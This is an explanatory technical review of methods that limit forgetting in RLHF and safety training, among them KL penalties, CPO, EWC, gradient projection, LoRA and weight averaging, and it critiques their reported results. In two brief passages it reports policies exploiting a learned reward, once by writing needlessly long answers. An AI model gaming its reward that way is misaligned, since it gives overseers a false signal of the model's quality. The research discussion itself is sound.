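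The researchers conclude that the KL penalty limits learning without reliably helping retention, but their results are more favourable to the penalty than that. On both models, the loss after learning was smaller with the penalty (6.50 points compared with 11.61 on the 2-billion-parameter model). The smaller model may have lost less because it learned much less with the penalty and so had less to forget. But on the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO with the penalty learned navigation better (53.86% compared with 46.14%) and ended with a higher score (32.72% compared with 15.26%). A penalty on current prompts may therefore protect some old skills, especially when old and new prompts are similar. With one set of results per model, it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

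CPO's advantage also depended on the model:

- With 8 billion parameters, it finished at 67.48%, well above GRPO at 56.56% and GSPO at 55.56%.
- With 2 billion parameters, it finished at 53.82%, compared with 49.89% for GSPO, and lost 11.52 points after learning. It did worse here even though it protected four times as large a share of the weights per task.

On other benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter CPO model scored higher on average than the original model. But on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, its score fell from 68.24 to 49.41, below GSPO's 59.87. Most of the gains were in mathematics and in reading charts and documents, which are close to what the model learns from MRCL.

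### Which part of CPO does the work?

The researchers replaced parts of CPO one at a time on the 4-billion-parameter model. All versions learned the new tasks about equally well, so their final scores can be compared fairly.

| Version | Score after all five tasks |
|---|---|
| GSPO, no penalty | 55.93 |
| Random weights protected, absolute penalty | 56.15 |
| Most-moved weights protected, squared penalty | 57.36 |
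| Most-moved weights protected, absolute penalty (CPO) | 67.32 |

The choice of which weights to protect matters, since protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights achieved almost nothing. The shape of the penalty mattered just as much. The pull of a squared penalty weakens as a weight gets closer to its old value, so many weights can each drift a little. An absolute penalty pulls equally hard at any distance and keeps most protected weights almost exactly where they were. The researchers found this pattern when they mapped how the weights moved, and they checked that the squared penalty was active during training.

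This result is discouraging for EWC, which uses a squared penalty, but it isn't a direct test. The squared version gave all protected weights equal importance, and the researchers didn't compare CPO with EWC itself. They also found that the KL on old tasks was much lower with CPO than with GSPO, which fits their explanation of why CPO works.

In a single RLHF run, CPO's protected set is empty, so CPO would be the same as ordinary training. Developers could fill the set with the weights that moved most between the base model and the SFT model. That would protect what SFT changed, such as instruction following, but not necessarily the weights that pretraining had already settled, which may matter for French or arithmetic.

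The second problem arises with repeated rounds of RLHF. If the policy learned to exploit the reward model in one round, the weights that produce the exploit would be among those that moved most. CPO would then protect the exploit in the next round, when training with a better reward model might otherwise have removed it. The risk is lower with a verifiable reward, if the check is sound.

### EWC with a learned reward

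An earlier project did combine EWC with RLHF and a learned reward. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, split the SFT data and the preference data into slices and trained on them alternately. Each preference slice used PPO or DPO with an extra term:

(λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_SFT,i)²

where θ_SFT holds the weights at the end of the preceding SFT slice. When the model returned to SFT, a matching term protected what it had learned from preferences.

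Wang and colleagues also estimated importance from movement, but for whole groups of weights. If C_i is the mean squared change in group i, its importance is

F_i = F_max · exp(C_i) / Σ exp(C_j)

with F_max set to 50 for summaries and 100 for dialogue. They added up the changes from all earlier slices of the same kind.

The method was tested on Llama 2 models, on summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The standard method is SFT followed by PPO or DPO.

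| Model | Summaries, standard | Summaries, hybrid | Dialogue, standard | Dialogue, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO | 63.80 | 72.52 | 55.63 | 57.12 |
| 7B, DPO | 61.37 | 70.58 | 54.23 | 58.10 |
| 13B, PPO | 71.67 | 78.81 | 61.16 | 62.32 |
| 13B, DPO | 69.40 | 74.92 | 64.31 | 67.45 |

The gains were large for summaries and smaller for dialogue. To test each part of the method separately, Wang and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue with DPO and compared win rates on validation prompts. Standard DPO reached 53.80%, alternation alone 54.75%, EWC alone 56.92%, and both together 60.10%, so EWC helped with and without alternation. Freezing the 20% of parameters with the highest importance usually worked less well than the EWC penalty.

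These win rates measure quality on the tasks the models trained on, not whether general abilities survived. The human ratings give slightly better evidence of that. In dialogue with the 13-billion-parameter model, standard PPO lowered fluency from 8.84 after SFT to 8.39, and accuracy from 7.77 to 7.62. The hybrid method stayed close to the SFT scores, at 8.80 and 7.70, but did slightly worse than standard PPO on helpfulness and avoiding toxic answers.

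Unless the weight changes are rescaled first, the importance formula probably has little effect on the penalty, which treats every group almost alike. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight that moved steadily in one direction for 500 steps would typically change by about 0.005. The square of that is 0.000025, and exp(0.000025) is 1.000025, so a group whose weights all moved that far would get only 0.0025% more importance than a group that hadn't moved.

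The comparison with the original EWC is consistent with this. Estimating Fisher information from the training examples gave a win rate of 58.32%, against 58.10% for the movement formula. The Fisher estimate took 1.64 times as long as standard DPO and used 73.55 gigabytes of memory, while the formula took 1.26 times as long and used 61.13 gigabytes. If detailed importance weights add so little, the plain weight penalty that Bansal and Sanghavi found effective in SFT would be a sensible first choice for RLHF too. The CPO results suggest trying an absolute penalty as well as a squared one.

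### Choosing and resetting the reference policy

The KL penalty can only preserve behaviour that the reference policy still has. The SFT model is the usual choice because it already follows instructions, but it may have lost some of the base model's abilities. After several rounds of RLHF, developers may prefer the latest policy as the reference, so that the penalty also protects earlier preference training. However, the penalty then can't preserve any abilities that the model lost during those rounds.

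Suppose two answers start equally likely, and the reward model scores the new one a point higher than the old one. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, the new answer is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the old one under the optimal policy. If developers then make this policy the reference and train again with the same reward, the ratio grows by the same factor again.

| Round | Probability of the old answer | KL from latest reference | KL from original policy |
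|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Three rounds of training, with the reference reset to the current policy after each, have the same optimum as a single round with a third of the KL penalty. Someone who tracks only the KL from the latest reference would think the policy was stabilising, even while the old answer was disappearing. Developers who reset the reference should therefore keep the original policy and keep measuring the distance from it, ideally on old prompts too.

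He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, move the reference continuously. They argue that standard PPO is too restrictive because it requires the policy to stay close to both the initial policy π_0 and the current policy π_t. As these two move apart, fewer policies are close to both. Their objective combines the two limits:

average advantage − β · [α · KL(π || π_0) + (1 − α) · KL(π || π_t)]

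This is equivalent to a single KL penalty with a reference policy proportional to π_0^α · π_t^(1−α). If there are only two possible answers, the log-odds under this reference are an average of those under π_0 and π_t, weighted by α and 1−α. For example, if the initial policy gives an old answer 90% probability and the current policy gives it 50%, the reference gives it 75% with α = 0.5 but only 55% with α = 0.1.

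The long-run effect follows from repeating this step. Let d be the difference in reward between two answers. Each exact optimum has log-odds equal to

α · (initial log-odds) + (1 − α) · (current log-odds) + d/β

and the process settles when the current log-odds equal the initial ones plus d/(αβ). That is the optimum of an ordinary KL penalty with strength αβ. With α = 0.1, the policy can eventually move as far as it would under a fixed reference with a tenth of the penalty. With α = 0 there is no resting point, and only the length of the run limits the drift.

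He et al. found that lowering α, which sets the strength of the pull towards the initial policy, raised rewards and made answers longer. With α at zero, the policy exploited the reward by writing needlessly long answers, 8% of which never reached an end marker. So even a small pull towards the initial policy was useful.

Their practical method, DAR, samples responses from the current policy and runs a weighted form of SFT on them. The weight of a response is

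(π_0(y | x)/π_t(y | x))^α · exp(A/β)

where A is the advantage, and a cap limits the weight. With α = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses only about a fifth of its weight. The cap also changes the balance between reward and reference. With β = 0.05 and the cap of 20 that worked best, a response that both policies find equally likely reaches the cap when its reward is just 0.15 standard deviations above average. Actual training therefore won't settle exactly where the formula above predicts.

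With a large language model as judge, DAR's average win rate against the initial policy was 92.42% on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 85.15% for GRPO. Adding the second KL term to PPO raised its win rate on helpfulness from 80.87% to 90.37% when clipping was kept, and to 88.40% when it was removed. DAR's advantage over GRPO was smaller with a reward model trained on human preferences. DAR won 54.17% of comparisons with the initial policy on AlpacaEval, while GRPO won 50.50% and RLOO, another method without a critic, won 52.25%.

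These comparisons measure answer quality, not how well the model keeps its old abilities. He et al. also report that DAR earns more reward for a given KL, but for DAR they use the combined KL, which mostly measures distance from the current policy when α is small. A policy could be far from its starting point and still have a low combined KL, so this result is weak evidence that DAR limits forgetting.

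Their argument for a moving reference applies to the training prompts, where the policy is supposed to change, but it doesn't justify letting the policy drift on old prompts. Developers could use a moving reference on the new prompts and a fixed one on the old prompts, with a separate penalty for each. This would use more memory if the two references were different models. Neither He and colleagues nor the CPO experiments tested this combination.

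## Can training avoid the weight changes that damage old abilities?

A penalty discourages harmful weight changes but still allows them when the reward is large enough. Gradient projection removes the harmful part of each update before the weights change. LoRA restricts all weight changes to a low-rank form, whether or not they are harmful.

### Projection in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient (3, 4) points in the direction that improves the new task fastest. If old abilities depend only on the first weight, projection removes the first component and leaves (0, 4). The model still learns the new task, but a small step at the same learning rate brings only 64% (16/25) of the original improvement.

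In a real model, the protected directions are combinations of many weights. Developers can find them from the gradient of a loss on old examples, but then the guarantee holds only for small steps. Suppose the old loss is w₁ + w₂²/2. When both weights are zero, its gradient is (1, 0), so projection allows any change to w₂. Moving w₂ from zero to 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.005, but moving it to 1 raises the loss by 0.5.

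Developers can also record the inputs each layer receives from old examples, then allow only weight changes that keep the layer's outputs for those inputs the same. Suppose a layer with weights w₁ and w₂ turns an input (k₁, k₂) into w₁k₁ + w₂k₂. If the old input is (1, 0), no change to w₂ can affect the output. But this guarantee covers only the recorded inputs. For a slightly different input, (0.9, 0.1), adding 4 to w₂ changes the output by 0.4.

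### Null-space constrained policy optimisation

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, used layer inputs to protect general abilities during safety training. Their method, NSPO, adds a projection to GRPO:

1. Run the starting model on 1,000 examples of general instructions, maths and code. For each weight matrix W, collect the input vectors as the columns of a matrix K.
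2. Compute the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. These are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the recorded inputs use that direction.
3. Keep the directions with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005 as the columns of a matrix U. Together they approximate the null space, the directions that the recorded inputs don't use at all.
4. During training, replace the policy gradient G for W with G·UUᵀ.

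The projection applies to the reward part of the gradient. Niu and colleagues drop the KL penalty because it pulls the policy back towards a less safe reference model.

Niu and colleagues prove that the projected gradient is never longer than the original and that a small enough step along it doesn't worsen the safety objective. With an exact null space, the update also leaves every layer's output on the recorded inputs unchanged. The proof covers only the recorded examples, although they present this result as protection for general abilities. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update separately, which can reintroduce movement in protected directions unless the projection comes after the rescaling.

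The learned reward came from Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier of unsafe content. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct as percentages. The first two tests measure harmful answers, so lower scores are better.

| Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 34.15 | 63.79 | 75.44 | 27.55 | 96.15 |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.67 | 14.83 | 57.78 | 62.55 | 22.85 | 93.60 |
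| SafeRLHF | 41.34 | 44.77 | 58.91 | 51.71 | 13.20 | 52.55 |
| W-DOOR | 2.81 | 30.46 | 62.50 | 71.11 | 20.11 | 91.61 |
| BFPO | 4.16 | 29.73 | 63.98 | 78.32 | 28.10 | 97.20 |
| NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 63.64 | 76.42 | 27.10 | 93.23 |

SafeRLHF trains separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. W-DOOR combines SFT on safe answers with a penalty on harmful ones, and BFPO learns from preference pairs that cover both safety and helpfulness. BFPO kept general abilities slightly better than NSPO but was much less safe. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO and W-DOOR both reduced harmful answers on HarmBench from 13.83% to about 0.5%, but W-DOOR's GSM8K score fell from 81.65 to 57.85, while NSPO's was 81.96.

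The seven safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they can't detect whether a model also refuses harmless requests that look similar. AlpacaEval is a partial check, and NSPO lost almost three points on it with Llama.

A comparison with plain GRPO isolates the effect of the projection better. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but damaged their general abilities, and adding the penalty protected those abilities but gave up much of the safety gain. NSPO did well on both. However, Niu and colleagues give the penalty's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, and testing a single weight can't show the best trade-off a penalty could achieve. Their settings also list a full pass over the data for GRPO but only 0.4 of a pass for NSPO, so longer training may explain some of GRPO's forgetting.

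The claim that NSPO needs only 40% of the safety data is based on the shorter run. That run used 11,000 of the roughly 27,000 examples in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety judgements, while the baselines used all of them. Training NSPO on the full dataset made almost no difference, so 40% was evidently enough for NSPO. But the baselines might have done as well with less data too, so the comparison doesn't show that projection saves data. NSPO's rewards also came from Llama Guard, a classifier that somebody else had already trained, so the human labels seem to have played no direct part in NSPO's training. The method saves labels mainly by relying on that classifier.

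When Niu and colleagues increased the sample of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general abilities improved but safety fell, because recording more inputs leaves fewer directions in which safety training can change the weights. A mixture of subjects protected general abilities better than maths, code or general instructions alone.

### Recomputing the protected directions

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, instead protect the gradients of two reference losses. One loss uses 200 examples of helpful answers and the other uses 200 examples of truthful ones. At regular intervals, their method, OGPSA, computes the gradient of each loss and turns the pair into perpendicular unit directions u₁ and u₂. It then replaces each safety gradient g with

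g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

Unlike the projection used for the HPSv3++ reward model, this one removes the shared component even when that component would have reduced the reference loss. Sun and colleagues prove that the resulting direction improves safety fastest among those that leave both reference losses unchanged, to a first approximation.

They refreshed the directions every 30 steps during SFT and every 5 during DPO. With 10,000 safety examples and batches of 128, that is about 8 refreshes over three passes of SFT and 16 over one pass of DPO. Some results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct follow, in per cent. Higher is better on StrongReject, which tests resistance to jailbreaks.

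| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA (short factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.59 | 67.28 | 71.07 | 1.90 |
| SFT | 97.27 | 57.12 | 70.00 | 0.72 |
| SFT with LoRA | 96.62 | 51.20 | 69.07 | 0.42 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 94.81 | 60.26 | 70.93 | 2.88 |
| DPO | 97.66 | 41.22 | 66.21 | 0.25 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.35 | 58.99 | 69.64 | 0.62 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 85.89 | 63.77 | 71.57 | 3.05 |
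| SFT, then DPO | 99.87 | 43.25 | 69.00 | 0.28 |
| SFT, then DPO, with LoRA | 99.93 | 16.82 | 61.21 | 0.07 |
| SFT, then DPO, with OGPSA | 94.48 | 57.67 | 70.00 | 3.28 |

OGPSA prevented much of the loss in instruction following but reduced safety somewhat. The reduction was largest with DPO, where adding OGPSA lowered StrongReject by almost 12 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, adding OGPSA to DPO raised StrongReject from 63.60 to 72.64. The theory doesn't predict this increase, because projection removes part of the safety gradient.

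With OGPSA, the headline "average gain" over ten benchmarks rose from 19.74% to 32.98% for SFT followed by DPO on Llama. This figure averages relative changes, so a benchmark with a tiny starting score has a huge influence on it. The difference in SimpleQA scores, 0.28 with the plain method and 3.28 with OGPSA, contributes 15.8 points, which is more than the whole improvement. Without SimpleQA, the average would be 31.4% for the plain method and 28.6% for OGPSA. The individual scores are a better guide, and they show a trade-off between safety and usefulness more than a gain in both.

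It's also unclear what the reference directions protect. In SFT on Qwen, the helpful examples alone raised the SimpleQA score only from 0.79 to 1.16, while the truthful ones raised it to 3.70. These results suggest that each direction protects its own subject, but 200 school maths problems also raised the score to 3.44, although they contain no questions like SimpleQA's.

### Storage and changing data

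Both methods build their protected directions from old data, so changes in the policy's responses throughout RLHF training don't directly invalidate either projection.

NSPO computes its projection matrices once, from recorded inputs. If the null space were exact, those inputs would never change, because each layer would pass the same outputs to the next. In practice, small errors can build up. The recorded examples are also fixed texts, while a trained policy continues from text it has generated itself. If the policy learns to open maths answers with a warning, the rest of the answer may depend on inputs that NSPO never recorded.

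OGPSA's directions go out of date as the weights change. In the DPO runs on Qwen, it scored 3.35 on SimpleQA when the directions were refreshed every five steps and 1.50 without refreshes, about the same as plain DPO. A refresh protects the model's current abilities but doesn't restore any it has already lost. On-policy training might need more frequent refreshes, but Sun and colleagues report results only for SFT and DPO.

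Both methods need a lot of storage. If NSPO covers every matrix in Llama 3 8B, its projections contain about 8 billion numbers, as many as the model has weights. It keeps most of them in ordinary memory and loads one layer's matrix at a time. OGPSA's two directions contain about 16 billion numbers for a model that size, and developers must also keep the 400 examples. NSPO is faster than the KL penalty it replaces. A training step on Llama took 85 seconds with NSPO, compared with 108 for GRPO with the penalty and 81 without it. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, and over four hours with 10,000 general examples mixed in.

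### LoRA under SFT and reinforcement learning

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, LoRA reduced forgetting after DPO, but it made instruction following worse after SFT and much worse after SFT followed by DPO. Qwen also did much worse after both stages, scoring 29.39 on IFEval with LoRA compared with 51.94 with full training. The LoRA runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, a hundred times the rate given for the other runs, so the damage may come more from the learning rate than from LoRA itself. LoRA did better in two earlier sets of SFT experiments, Bansal and Sanghavi's and CapTrack's, where it reduced forgetting but also reduced learning.

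Most of the evidence on LoRA in on-policy reinforcement learning concerns how well it learns. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 report by Schulman in which LoRA matched full training under reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. If that holds for RLHF, using LoRA wouldn't reduce reward the way it reduces learning of new skills in SFT. But matching full training's reward doesn't show how well LoRA preserves old abilities, and a rank-1 correction can still change every number in a weight matrix by a large amount.

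Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the strongest directions in each weight matrix. It had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in training with verifiable rewards, and forcing updates into those directions often made training collapse. The team concludes that updating the strongest directions suits SFT but not reinforcement learning. Researchers would have to compare old abilities at equal reward, across several ranks and learning rates, to find out whether LoRA limits forgetting in RLHF.

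### Does reinforcement learning change only a small subnetwork?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of public models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. They counted DPO and other preference methods as reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning updates were sparse but had nearly full rank, and the changed weights were spread over almost all layers.

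Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with an on-policy method called PRIME, and froze every weight that hadn't changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the originals, averaging 41.9 versus 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 versus 69.8 for PRIME. They suggest that changing fewer weights may explain why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities, but they didn't measure forgetting.

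Rounding is a simpler explanation for the sparsity, and Shenfeld and colleagues found it in their own runs. The models used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, the available values are about 0.00012 apart, so the weight must move by about 0.00006 before the stored number changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step is twenty times too small. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

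*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) supports this account. It found that gradients are dense, but reinforcement learning needs small learning rates to stay stable, and rounding hides most of the resulting changes. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that sparsity falls as training continues, as one would expect if small changes gradually add up to ones large enough to survive rounding.

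Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, and a higher learning rate largely removed the sparsity in their tests. But they argue that rounding can't be the whole cause, because common training software accumulates updates in 32-bit numbers. They also found that separate runs from the same model tend to change the same weights. In one attention matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Some of this overlap could still come from rounding, because smaller weights need smaller movements to register a change, and runs from the same model start with the same small weights.

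The subnetwork idea is poorly suited to preventing forgetting, mainly because it protects the wrong weights. Freezing weights that would barely have moved prevents little of the damage, because most of it must come from the weights that do move. Sparse updates are also an unreliable sign that a model has kept its old abilities. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, but Chen and colleagues found that a similar method, Self-SFT, caused heavy forgetting in a different model.

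Choosing which weights to update by a rule designed for SFT can also hurt reinforcement learning. When Zhu and colleagues updated only the weights most closely tied to each matrix's strongest directions, reinforcement learning did worst in both accuracy and KL from the starting model. Updating small weights outside those directions gave results close to those of full training. The rounding problem affects CPO's choice of protected weights less because CPO picks the ones that moved furthest. A method that marks weights only as changed or unchanged should compare them in 32-bit precision, or the result will depend partly on the learning rate and the size of each weight.

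Rounding can weaken projection too. Suppose old abilities depend on the sum of two weights, 0.01 and 0.1, and a projected update raises the first by 0.0001 and lowers the second by the same amount, which should leave the sum unchanged. In bfloat16, the first weight changes but the second rounds back to its old value, so the model that generates the next responses has a different sum.

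## Does averaging the weights before and after RLHF recover lost abilities?

Unlike gradient projection and LoRA, model averaging changes the weights only after training has finished:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ_0 + α · θ

Here θ_0 is the weights before RLHF and θ is the weights after it, so α is the RLHF model's share of the average. The result is a single model the same size as the original, and developers can try many values of α without retraining.

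### Why a mixture can keep much of both

Suppose the loss on an old task is lowest at θ_0 and rises with the square of the distance from it, while the reward peaks at θ and falls with the square of the distance from θ. At α = 0.5, the mixture then keeps 75% of the reward gain with 25% of the old-task damage. At α = 0.2, it keeps 36% of the gain with 4% of the damage.

But training often stops while the reward is still rising, and moving the weights halfway back to their pre-RLHF values can then remove about half the gain. Bansal and Sanghavi saw a similar effect in a supervised run on OLMo-1B, where averaging at α = 0.5 recovered 54% of the lost abilities but also removed 54% of the gain on school maths.

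Averaging can also fail completely. A tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged with weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but the average of those weights, (0, 0), always returns zero. Large networks can likewise reach equally good solutions whose average performs poorly. *Agentic-VLA* (2026), which averages robot policies, gives this as the reason merging independently trained networks is fragile. It argues that its own merges should work because the policies share a starting point and have stayed close to it. The models before and after RLHF also share a starting point, but a long run may move them too far apart to average well.

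### The OpenLLaMA comparison

The main evidence on RLHF is fairly old and comes from small models. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with public pretraining data. They tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to get θ_0. They then ran ten rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a learned reward model, on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each round used 2,048 prompts, with 32 responses per prompt.

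As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with most of the remedies that developers use in supervised fine-tuning:

| Remedy | Settings tried |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the ten rounds |
| Absolute penalty on weight changes | Five strengths, 0.04 to 1 |
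| Squared penalty on weight changes | Five strengths, 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation (squared difference in output probabilities) | Strengths of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 |
| KL penalty, with PPO | β of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay of pretraining text | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the RLHF data |
| Averaging | α from 0 to 1 |

All the methods reduced forgetting but also lowered reward somewhat. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the methods that use no old data. It also beat the KL penalty, which reduced forgetting only partly even at its highest setting. Lin and colleagues couldn't usefully set the penalty coefficient below 0.05, because PPO then collapsed before reaching its best reward.

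Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even though at the highest setting the model saw four pretraining tokens for every RLHF token. Lin and colleagues suspect that the replayed sample was too small to cover every ability. With 400 million tokens of RLHF data, the largest replay set comes to 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining data, though they report 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another. PPO-ptx likewise recovered reading comprehension better than translation.

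The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Lin and colleagues didn't test the penalties, LoRA or distillation in a live RLHF run. They collected the best responses from a finished run, went back to θ_0 and fine-tuned it on that fixed collection with each remedy. Although the rewards were learned and the responses came from the policy's own training, this step was ordinary SFT, so it can't show how well a weight penalty works when the policy keeps generating new responses. The exception is the KL penalty, which they tested in PPO itself.

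Second, averaging was easier to tune, because each new α requires only another evaluation, while each new penalty strength requires another training run. Three distillation strengths, spaced a hundredfold apart, could easily miss the best one. Developers would also have to retrain for each penalty strength, so this advantage matters in practice, but the result doesn't show that averaging would beat a carefully tuned penalty.

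### Different shares for different layers

Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26). They averaged the weights from before and after RLHF in one part at a time and kept the RLHF weights in the other two. With rejection sampling, PPO and DPO alike, averaging the input part improved on the RLHF model in both reward and old abilities, which a simple trade-off between the two would not explain.

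Their explanation starts from two models that each recognise n features of a text, of which n_o are the same. Each feature is unreliable and fails with probability p. If the two models do similar tasks, accuracy depends on

(1 − p) · √n for either model alone, and (1 − p) · √2 · n/√(n + n_o) for the average

The second quantity is 41% larger than the first when the models share no features, because different features rarely fail together. It is 15% larger when the models share half their features, and the two quantities are equal when the models share all of them. In this theory, averaging changes nothing for unrelated tasks. Lin and colleagues argue that averaging should help most in the early layers, because these handle basics that every task needs, such as word meaning.

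The theory treats a model as one layer of features plus a classifier, and assumes that different features don't interfere with each other. Under these assumptions, an average of two models can never collapse, although real averages sometimes do. The theory plausibly explains a gain in the early layers, but it doesn't help a developer judge whether a particular pair of models can be averaged without collapsing.

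The layer results led to a method called heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each part its own share:

1. Run RLHF as usual.
2. Have the RLHF model answer the training prompts, and keep about 2,000 answers drawn from the 5,000 with the highest rewards.
3. Choose an overall share α.
4. Find the shares α_1, α_2 and α_3 that make the averaged model most likely to produce those answers, subject to their mean being α.

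To keep the mean fixed, HMA writes the shares in terms of free numbers s_i:

α_i = K · α · (sigmoid(s_i) + ε) / Σ (sigmoid(s_j) + ε)

where K is the number of parts. (The paper prints the formula without K, which would make the shares add up to α.) The constant ε limits how unequal the shares can become. With three parts, α = 0.2 and ε = 1, each share must lie between 0.12 and 0.30.

Step 4 deliberately uses no data from old tasks. Lin and colleagues also tried AdaMerging, an existing method that fits a separate share for each of the 26 layers to labelled examples. When they fitted it to reading comprehension, the resulting model did poorly on common sense. HMA protects old abilities only by holding the mean share constant. With the model divided into three parts, it gave a better trade-off than plain averaging under all three RLHF algorithms. Using six or nine parts raised the reward further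 but lowered reading comprehension, presumably because more free shares make it easier to fit the reward while losing other abilities.

Lin and colleagues also applied HMA to two public models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B-β (built on Mistral-7B) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons in which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
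|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, but not by much. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the larger gain in win rate amounts to about ten extra wins. The table also leaves out the models' scores before DPO, so we can't tell what fraction of the lost ability HMA recovered.

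These results use α = 0.2, which Lin and colleagues recommend as a general setting that reduces forgetting without hurting alignment. Their formula gives the pre-RLHF weights an 80% share of the average at this setting. But the averaged model has a higher win rate than the full DPO model, which would be odd if it kept only a fifth of DPO's weight changes, so 0.2 may be the pre-RLHF model's share instead. Anyone copying the recommendation should test both 0.2 and 0.8.

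### Averaging during training

Other methods average while RLHF is still running. Most use an exponential moving average (EMA), a second copy of the weights that follows the policy at a distance:

θ_ema ← η · θ_ema + (1 − η) · θ

If η is 0.99 and the policy moves steadily, the copy trails it by about 100 steps. The starting weights' share of the average falls quickly, to 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, after 1,000 steps.

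*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) avoids this with two resets. At regular intervals, it resets the policy's weights to the moving average, then resets the moving average to the initial model, so each new average starts from θ_0. With η = 0.995 and a reset every 200 steps, for example, θ_0 would still make up 37% of the average to which the policy is reset. The objective needs no extra penalty. The method achieved higher reward with less drift than the methods it was compared with in a small translation experiment and in a test that rewarded positive film reviews. It also improved a LLaMA-7B chatbot for technical questions.

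Lin and colleagues also tested a method for which they cite Elastic Reset, and it did worse than averaging after training. But they describe the method as a moving average and don't mention resets, so this may not have been a fair test of Elastic Reset.

WARP, a 2024 method, averages policies at three points. During each RLHF run, the KL penalty uses a moving average of the policy as its reference. After several separate runs from the same starting model, WARP merges the resulting policies. It then averages the merged policy with the starting model, as in the formula at the top of this section, and the result can become the starting point for another round. In experiments with Gemma models, WARP achieved higher reward than ordinary RLHF at the same KL from the SFT model. That KL is measured on the training prompts, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the model kept its old abilities.

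The second step uses spherical interpolation instead of a straight average. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) gives the formula for two vectors v_0 and v_1 at an angle φ:

[sin((1 − t)φ) · v_0 + sin(tφ) · v_1] / sin φ

A straight average of two equally long vectors is shorter than either. If the vectors are at right angles, the average is only 71% as long as each of them, while a spherical average keeps the full length. WARP applies spherical averaging to the changes each run made to the weights. Changes from separate runs can point in quite different directions, in which case a straight average would undo part of what both runs learned.

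*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) merges at every training step rather than after training. The optimiser combines the update that raises the reward with the direction in which SFT moved the pretrained weights. One version, OnDARE, drops random entries from both before combining them, while another, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries and resolves sign conflicts. OnDARE scored higher than ordinary training on most benchmarks, but it did not consistently beat a plain linear merge made after training. Pulling each step in SFT's direction should mainly protect what SFT taught, so if SFT had already damaged the model's French, this method would probably not repair it.

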